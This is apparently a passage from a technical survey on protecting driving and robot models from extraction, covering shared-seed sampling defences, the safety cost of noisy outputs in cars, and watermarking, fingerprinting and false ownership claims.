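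Diao and colleagues' method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and controls only the random numbers. The service groups queries by meaning, then chooses the random seed (the starting value for the random numbers) based on the query's group and how many times the account has already asked about that group. For example, the third question about quadratic equations from one account gets the same seed as the third such question from any other. An attacker with 50 accounts therefore gets many near-duplicate answers, while someone with a single account still gets ordinary, independent ones.

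In the simplest case, where users send no text and just ask for another sample, all the accounts receive identical answers. If *K* accounts send *T* queries each, the usual bound on the gap between a copy's errors in training and in use shrinks in proportion to:

1 / √(*KT*)

With shared seeds, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √*T*, where *T* is the number of queries per account. If an attacker makes 20,000 queries from each of 50 accounts, the million answers lower the bound no more than 20,000 would, so it is about seven times as large as it would be without shared seeds.

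Diao and colleagues tested the method on language models by asking each question in ten different wordings. To imitate imperfect sorting, they gave matching questions the same seed only 70% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Test and copy | Before copying | Ordinary answers | Shared seeds | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
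| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copies kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement, so the defence left most of the value of copying intact. For image generators, the results depended heavily on how well the sharing worked. Their score measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better. When all the noise was shared and every query was sorted into the right group, one copy's score worsened from 8.5 without the defence to 29.8. When only 70% of the noise was shared and the service put 70% of queries in the right group, the score was 9.2.

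An attacker could also send all questions on one subject through one account, which would then receive independent answers. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this but think it would be hard to discover how the service sorts queries. The attacker may not need to know the exact sorting method, since dividing questions by subject could undo much of the sharing. However, an account that asks thousands of questions about quadratic equations is easier to spot.

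The method has no downside for ordinary users, but researchers who legitimately use many accounts would get less varied answers. It might also work on a planner like Alpamayo's, which turns random noise into a path. But most detectors always return the same boxes for the same picture, so they have no randomness to share. A rival copying a planner may also need only one good path per scene, in which case near-duplicates would hinder the rival less.

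### When the honest user is the car

The owner of a cloud service for driving models could check customers' identities, watch their accounts and round the model's answers. A customer who wants labels for recorded video can probably accept a delay or a slightly misplaced bounding box. Inside a car, the model's answers go mainly to the software that steers and brakes, so altering them can be dangerous.

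A planner might estimate a pedestrian's distance from the height of the box around them. With a typical camera, a person 1.7 metres tall might appear 34 pixels high at 50 metres, and that height is inversely proportional to distance. If noise makes the box 10 pixels too short, the planner puts the pedestrian at about 71 metres. At 20 metres per second, the car could then start braking about a second too late.

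The car could try to average out the noise over successive frames, as an attacker would, but it would need 100 frames to reduce an error of 10 pixels to 1 pixel. At ten frames a second, that takes ten seconds, during which the car would travel 200 metres. An attacker with a recording can take as long as necessary, so random noise harms the car more than it harms the attacker. Zhao and colleagues similarly find that in high-stakes applications generally, it is particularly difficult to protect a model without making it perform worse.

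Quotas do not work in a moving car either, because the model has to process every frame. A query detector could run on the car's computer, but PRADA already raises false alarms on sequences of road signs, and the computer cannot safely stop producing outputs during a drive. The computer could be programmed not to run when the car's sensors suggest that it is on a workbench. But an attacker who can supply false camera images can probably fake the wheel speed too, so protection on the workbench depends mainly on hardware locks.

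A carmaker could instead give the controller exact answers and add noise only to the data that leaves the computer, such as diagnostic readings, logs or the picture on the driver's screen. This would not affect safety, and it would hinder an attacker who plugs in a reader. But the car would still move the same way, so an attacker could film the steering wheel and record the car's path, speed and braking.

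In the experiments on Apollo's localisation filter, hiding the filter's estimates from the attacker made the copies only somewhat worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who only observes sends no queries to audit.

Noise in exported data also misleads people with good reasons to read it, including crash investigators and independent garages. A recorded position a metre off could show a car on the wrong side of a lane marking. The carmaker could keep an exact, encrypted record for investigators, but they would then need the carmaker's help to read it.

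### Why useful answers always teach something

Behind these trade-offs is a limit that applies to any defence which treats all customers alike. Suppose the service alters the answers to a share α of the inputs that honest customers send. An attacker sends similar inputs and trains a copy that disagrees with the service's answers on a share β of them. The copy can differ from the original model only where the service altered the answer or the copy failed to learn it. Its fidelity is therefore at least:

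1 − α − β

If the service alters 1% of its answers and the copy reproduces 95% of what the service returns, the copy agrees with the original at least 94% of the time. Altering more answers lowers this minimum, but honest customers also receive more altered answers.

The formula does not give the number of queries an attacker needs to make β small, which depends on the model, the images and the training method. For some models, the number may be too large to be practical. Zhao and colleagues say that existing theory cannot yet quantify how far a model can be extracted under different restrictions. An owner therefore cannot calculate a quota that is safe against every attack and still high enough for honest customers.

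The limit no longer holds if the service can give attackers worse answers than it gives everyone else, which is why so much of this research is about detection. A cloud service can look for shared payment details, coordinated timing or unnatural pictures. But a rival who buys a car and records ordinary drives leaves no such signs, and the carmaker cannot degrade the model for that rival without degrading it for other customers too.

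## Can a watermark prove that a model was copied?

A watermark can help an owner identify a stolen model and make a claim, although it does not prevent theft (Boenisch, 2020, *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*). A good watermark can give very strong statistical evidence that one model derives from another. But most watermarks survive only some kinds of copying, and checking for one in a rival's car usually means getting into the car's computer.

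### Where to put the mark

An owner can write a pattern into a model's weights, for example by training the model so that a secret set of weights encodes a serial number. To read the number, the owner needs the suspected copy's weights. A copy trained on the model's answers has its own weights, so it does not contain the pattern.

The owner can also train the model to give odd answers to secret inputs, called triggers. For example, a detector might learn to label a certain purple spiral as a bicycle. The owner can then send the spiral to a suspect model and check whether it answers "bicycle". A stolen file keeps this behaviour. Boenisch warns that a copy made by extraction may not. The likely reason is that the attacker queries the model with pictures of streets, which don't contain the trigger.

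A service can instead leave its model unchanged and alter a few of the answers it returns, in a pattern that any copy trained on them will learn. This can expose extraction, but it doesn't help if someone takes the model file itself.

| Mark | Stolen file | Copy made by extraction | Access needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the weights | Keeps it, unless the thief changes the weights enough | Loses it | Suspect's weights |
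| Secret triggers | Keeps them, unless retraining removes them | May lose them | Suspect's answers |
| Altered answers | Never had the mark | Keeps it if enough training answers carry it | Suspect's answers |

Boenisch adds that an owner can mark each customer's copy of the model differently, and so trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. A carmaker could do this for each car, but it would then have thousands of slightly different driving models to test.

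### Marking a detector's boxes

In *Bounding-box Watermarking*, Koda and Morikawa (2024) watermark the boxes that an object detector returns. They assume that the detector runs as a cloud service and that the attacker trains a copy on those boxes. The service makes some boxes slightly too large, but only around one secret kind of object.

1. The owner crops every object out of its training images. A separate network describes each crop with a list of numbers, so that similar objects get similar lists.
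2. A clustering program finds the tightest group that contains a chosen share of the objects, such as 2%. These are the trigger objects. In one collection they were mostly compact cars.
3. When a customer sends an image, the service checks whether each detected object belongs to the group. If it does, the service multiplies the width and height of the box by a factor δ and leaves its centre in place.

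When δ is 1.05, a 100-by-80-pixel box becomes 105 by 84. Its intersection over union with the original is 0.91, so a customer would hardly notice the change.

To test a suspect, the owner runs the same images through the suspect model and its own unaltered detector. For each object that both find, it divides the area of the suspect's box by the area of its own. The score is:

*S* = average ratio for trigger objects / average ratio for other objects

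A model that was not copied should score about 1, even if it draws all its boxes a little large. A copy that learned the 5% enlargement perfectly would score 1.05², or about 1.10.

For each setting, Koda and Morikawa trained 30 copies on altered answers and 30 innocent models on human labels for the same images. Each detection figure in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent model, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column gives the accuracy (mAP) of copies trained on unaltered answers and of copies trained on boxes enlarged by 5%.

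| Images | Share of objects chosen | Detection, 5% larger | Detection, 10% larger | Detection, 20% larger | Copy's mAP, unmarked and marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VOC07) | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67.4%, 67.5% |
| Traffic signs and lights | 3% | 90.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.4%, 82.3% |
| People in city streets (CityPersons) | 5% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 31.6%, 31.4% |

The watermark needs a recognisable group of objects. When the owner chose only 1% of the everyday objects, they were blurry scraps with little in common, and detection ranged from 43% to 67%. Copies also learn the watermark only weakly. On CityPersons, enlarging boxes by 20% in each direction increases their area by 44%, but the copies' boxes around trigger objects were typically only 9% larger than the owner's.

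A detection figure of 100% means that some threshold separates all 30 copies from all 30 innocent models. Having no false alarms in 30 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The innocent models were also unusually similar to the copies, with the same architecture and the same images. A real rival's detector would differ in both, and it might draw large boxes around compact cars even if it wasn't a copy. Something similar happened on CityPersons, where even copies trained on unaltered answers scored higher than innocent models 87% of the time.

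The copies lost almost no accuracy, but Koda and Morikawa do not report the accuracy of the altered answers that honest customers receive. Accuracy by their measure would barely drop anyway, because a perfect box enlarged by 20% still has an overlap of 0.69 with the true one, above the required 0.5.

The mark survived when the attacker deleted small weights or retrained the copy on clean labels, as long as the copy could still detect objects well. When the attacker could spot and discard 80% of the altered boxes, and those boxes had been enlarged by 5%, detection of the mark fell to 72% for everyday objects and 41% for traffic signs. Koda and Morikawa think it would be hard to spot so many, because ordinary boxes are also slightly wrong. An attacker whose images contain no trigger objects avoids the mark entirely.

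### When the box is wrong on purpose

An enlarged box matters most in a car that judges distance from the box's height. A pedestrian 50 metres away would appear to be 47.6 metres away if the box were 5% taller, and 41.7 metres away if it were 20% taller. The car would brake early, which is safer than braking late, though it might surprise the driver behind. A wider box could also make a usable gap look too narrow.

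This error affects the same kind of object in every frame, so it does not average out as random noise would. The clustering program selects that kind for its compactness, without regard to safety. On CityPersons, it selected people and riders in the dark, who are already hard to detect.

A carmaker that altered only the boxes leaving the computer would catch only copies trained on those boxes. If it put altered boxes into the driving software, it would have to show that they were harmless and, after a crash, explain why it had deliberately introduced an error. It could hardly do either without telling the safety assessor which objects were affected, and the watermark depends on keeping that secret.

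### How strong is a match?

Suppose an owner has trained a sign classifier with ten categories to give secret answers to 100 abstract pictures, choosing each answer at random from the ten categories. A suspect model gives the secret answer to 30 of the pictures. An unaltered copy of the owner's model would give nearly all the secret answers, but a copy that a thief had retrained might give only some of them.

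An innocent model has a 10% chance of agreeing on each picture, so it should agree on about ten. If *X* is the number of agreements, the probability of 30 or more is the tail of a binomial distribution:

P(*X* ≥ 30) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 30 to 100

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* pictures out of 100. The sum is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 41 million. Even a threshold of 21 agreements would wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand models that were not copied.

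This result depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of agreement really is 10%. If innocent models agree on 20% of the pictures, 30 agreements happen about once in 89 tests.
- The agreements are independent. Suppose the pictures come in ten groups of ten near-duplicates, each group with a single secret answer, and a model that agrees on one picture agrees on its whole group. An innocent model then needs only three lucky groups, which has a probability of 7%.
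- The owner fixed the pictures and answers before it saw the suspect model, and it reports the result for every picture.
- The owner tested only one suspect. If it tested 1,000 innocent models, the chance of at least one such match would be about one in 41,000.

The owner can ensure the first two by choosing the pictures first and then drawing a random answer for each one separately. An independently trained model that labelled every picture a stop sign would still match only about ten of those answers.

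A model that was not copied would produce this result one time in 41 million. This differs from the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence. A match also does not show how the copier got the model, which a court would need to know to decide whether the copying was unlawful.

### Fingerprints and dataset inference

An owner who has not planted a watermark can use fingerprinting, which means finding inputs on which the finished model already behaves unusually. The billboard that the detector mistakes for a lorry is a natural candidate, because a faithful copy would make the same mistake. *LiteGuard* (2026) describes a method that pairs each fingerprint input with a verifier, which turns the suspect model's output into a score between 0 and 1. The owner averages the scores and calls the suspect a copy if the average exceeds a threshold.

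Fingerprints need no deliberate errors and can protect models that are already in use. But a mistake that survives retraining may be one that most detectors make. Many detectors might, for example, mistake a life-size picture of a lorry for a real one. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes how to make fingerprints that survive changes to a copy without also matching independently trained models as an open question.

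Dataset inference looks for traces of the owner's training data instead. It works like membership inference but combines the evidence from thousands of records. Suppose the owner measures the suspect model's confidence on 1,000 private training scenes and 1,000 similar scenes held back from training. Average confidence is 0.02 higher on the training scenes, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 tests. With 4,000 scenes of each kind, luck would produce the same gap about once in 250,000 tests.

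The calculation works only if the owner chose at random which scenes to hold back, so that a model that wasn't copied would perform differently on the two sets only by chance. The scenes must also come from separate drives, because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent evidence. Finally, the training scenes must be private. If both companies trained on the same public collection, the rival's model would show the gap even if the rival had copied nothing.

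### False accusations

Most research on these methods assumes an honest owner and a dishonest suspect. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines a dishonest accuser and an innocent suspect. The accuser makes small changes to some pictures until its own model mislabels them, then registers those pictures as its triggers. Such pictures often fool other models in the same way, so a rival's independently trained model may also give the "secret" answers.

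A common safeguard is to register the triggers with a trusted timestamp. This stops someone from inventing a watermark after seeing a rival's model, but it does not stop this attack, because the accuser can prepare the triggers before the rival's model exists. Liu and colleagues made successful false claims against all five methods they tested, including dataset inference. Their targets included the model behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

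The result also depends on the threshold for calling a model a copy. A judge could train some independent models and set the threshold at the highest agreement any of them reaches, but this is low enough to make false claims easy. The judge could instead make some copies and use the lowest agreement among them, but then a thief can escape by weakening the watermark a little. Liu and colleagues think an average over both kinds of model is the most sensible choice in practice.

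For triggers like the 100 abstract pictures, someone other than the accuser can draw the answers at random after the accuser has submitted the pictures, so that the accuser cannot choose pictures to suit the answers. This check does not work for fingerprints, because their answers come from the model itself. *FIT-Print* (2025) attributes the problem to tests that only measure whether two models respond alike, and proposes comparing the suspect's responses with a specific target instead.

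An honest owner can also wrongly conclude that a model was copied. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified version of their detector on an official model without the watermark, and it reported the watermark with 98% confidence. Their full version reported less than 1% confidence for clean models.

### Watermarks for policies

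An early watermark for policies used secret states as triggers. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a policy for the pole-balancing task CartPole to follow a hidden sequence of states that never occur in normal use. Chen and colleagues then used imitation to copy policies with this kind of watermark. Their copies balanced the pole as well as the originals but behaved quite differently in the secret states, for all three training algorithms they tried. The copies had learned only from ordinary behaviour, so they had no chance to learn the watermarked behaviour.

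Sun and colleagues have more recently watermarked vision-language-action models, the family that includes Alpamayo, though their tests use simulated robot arms. They hide a faint pattern in the training images. To check a suspect model, the owner replaces two of its internal parts with specially trained ones that reveal whether the model learned the pattern. The mark remained detectable with nearly 100% confidence after further training and after heavy compression. It also survived distillation, but the student model in that test learned from the original's internal signals, which an outsider would not have, as well as from its actions. To swap the parts, the owner also needs a court order or the cooperation of whoever holds the suspect model.

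Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, put the mark in the random noise from which such a model generates its actions. If *z* is ordinary noise and *r* is noise generated from a secret key, the model starts from:

*z′* = √(1 − β²) × *z* + β × *r*

With β at 0.6, *z* at 1 and *r* at −0.5, the result is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. The mixture has the same distribution as ordinary noise, so someone without the key sees nothing unusual. The owner records the robot's actions, estimates the noise that produced them, and compares it with the key. With 16 recorded attempts at a task, the test recognised every marked model at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the hardest case, though, an attacker could hide the mark by strongly smoothing the robot's movements or adding jitter, with little effect on how well it did the task.

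The mark disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained a new model on the marked model's actions. Detection fell to 50.4% and 50.8% for the two models they tested, about the level of guessing. With a cruder mark, which shifted the noise in a repeatable way that depended on the situation, detection stayed at 74% to 87%, but the mark was less well hidden and offered far fewer distinct keys. A copy can learn only patterns that recur in the original model's actions, and an attacker can look for those patterns too.

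*Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) tries to avoid this by putting the mark into choices between equally good actions. It was designed for groups of software agents, but a driving policy might similarly be secretly trained to favour one of two equally safe places to wait, and a copy would pick up that preference along with the rest of its driving. Nobody seems to have published a test of any watermark on a network that drives a car.

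### Testing a rival's car from outside

Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, have come closest to a mark that an owner could read from the pavement. Many robot policies vary their actions slightly at random. Their method, CoNoCo, replaces this variation with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a secret range of frequencies. The owner films the robot, estimates its speed from the video, and measures how closely the movement follows the secret noise. This measure, called coherency, runs from 0 to 1. In an idealised system it equals:

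√(*R* / (*R* + 1))

Here *R* is the power of the mark in the recording divided by the power of everything else at those frequencies. If the two powers are equal, the coherency is 0.71. If the mark has a hundredth of the power of everything else, the coherency is 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a short recording.

Amir and colleagues detected the mark in small wheeled robots from about 1,000 decisions, or 50 seconds of movement, using external motion-tracking cameras. Ordinary video also worked in simulation. They suggest regulators could use the method to check which software a self-driving car is running. In *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) extended the method to controllers with no randomness of their own by adding a little noise. They also used four robots to send an eight-bit message in ten seconds.

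On a car, that noise would be a slight wobble in steering or speed. It would have to be too small to bother passengers but large enough to detect despite wind, bumps and camera errors. The experiments also used fixed cameras with a clear view, which is rarely possible in traffic.

Researchers disagree about how easily a thief could remove the mark. Liu and colleagues found that a narrow filter removed this kind of mark with little loss in the robot's performance. Amir and colleagues report that filtering badly distorts the robot's behaviour, but in their simulation 60% of the policy's own signal lay in the secret range. They advise owners to choose a range that the policy hardly uses, where a filter should do much less damage.

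A thief may not need a filter, because CoNoCo adds its noise while the policy runs. Someone who took only the weights could run them with ordinary noise. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that distillation might also remove the mark, but they did not test this. The method is therefore best suited to catching someone who runs the owner's complete software without permission.

A claimant could also buy the rival's car and test it on private ground. It might print 100 trigger signs, drive the car past them, and note what the screen displays. It should do the same with its own car, to check that the triggers work through a windscreen, and with several unrelated makes, to find out how often they produce the secret answers by chance. Whoever reads the screen should not know those answers. The car's map and its stored record of earlier signs could still mask the detector's output, and many screens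 show only a few kinds of object. Each test also risks revealing triggers to the rival, whose car may record them, so the claimant should save some for court.

Feeding the triggers straight into the car's computer would give a much clearer answer. But the claimant would have to get past the rival's encryption and secure boot, the same kinds of protection the claimant uses to guard its own weights.
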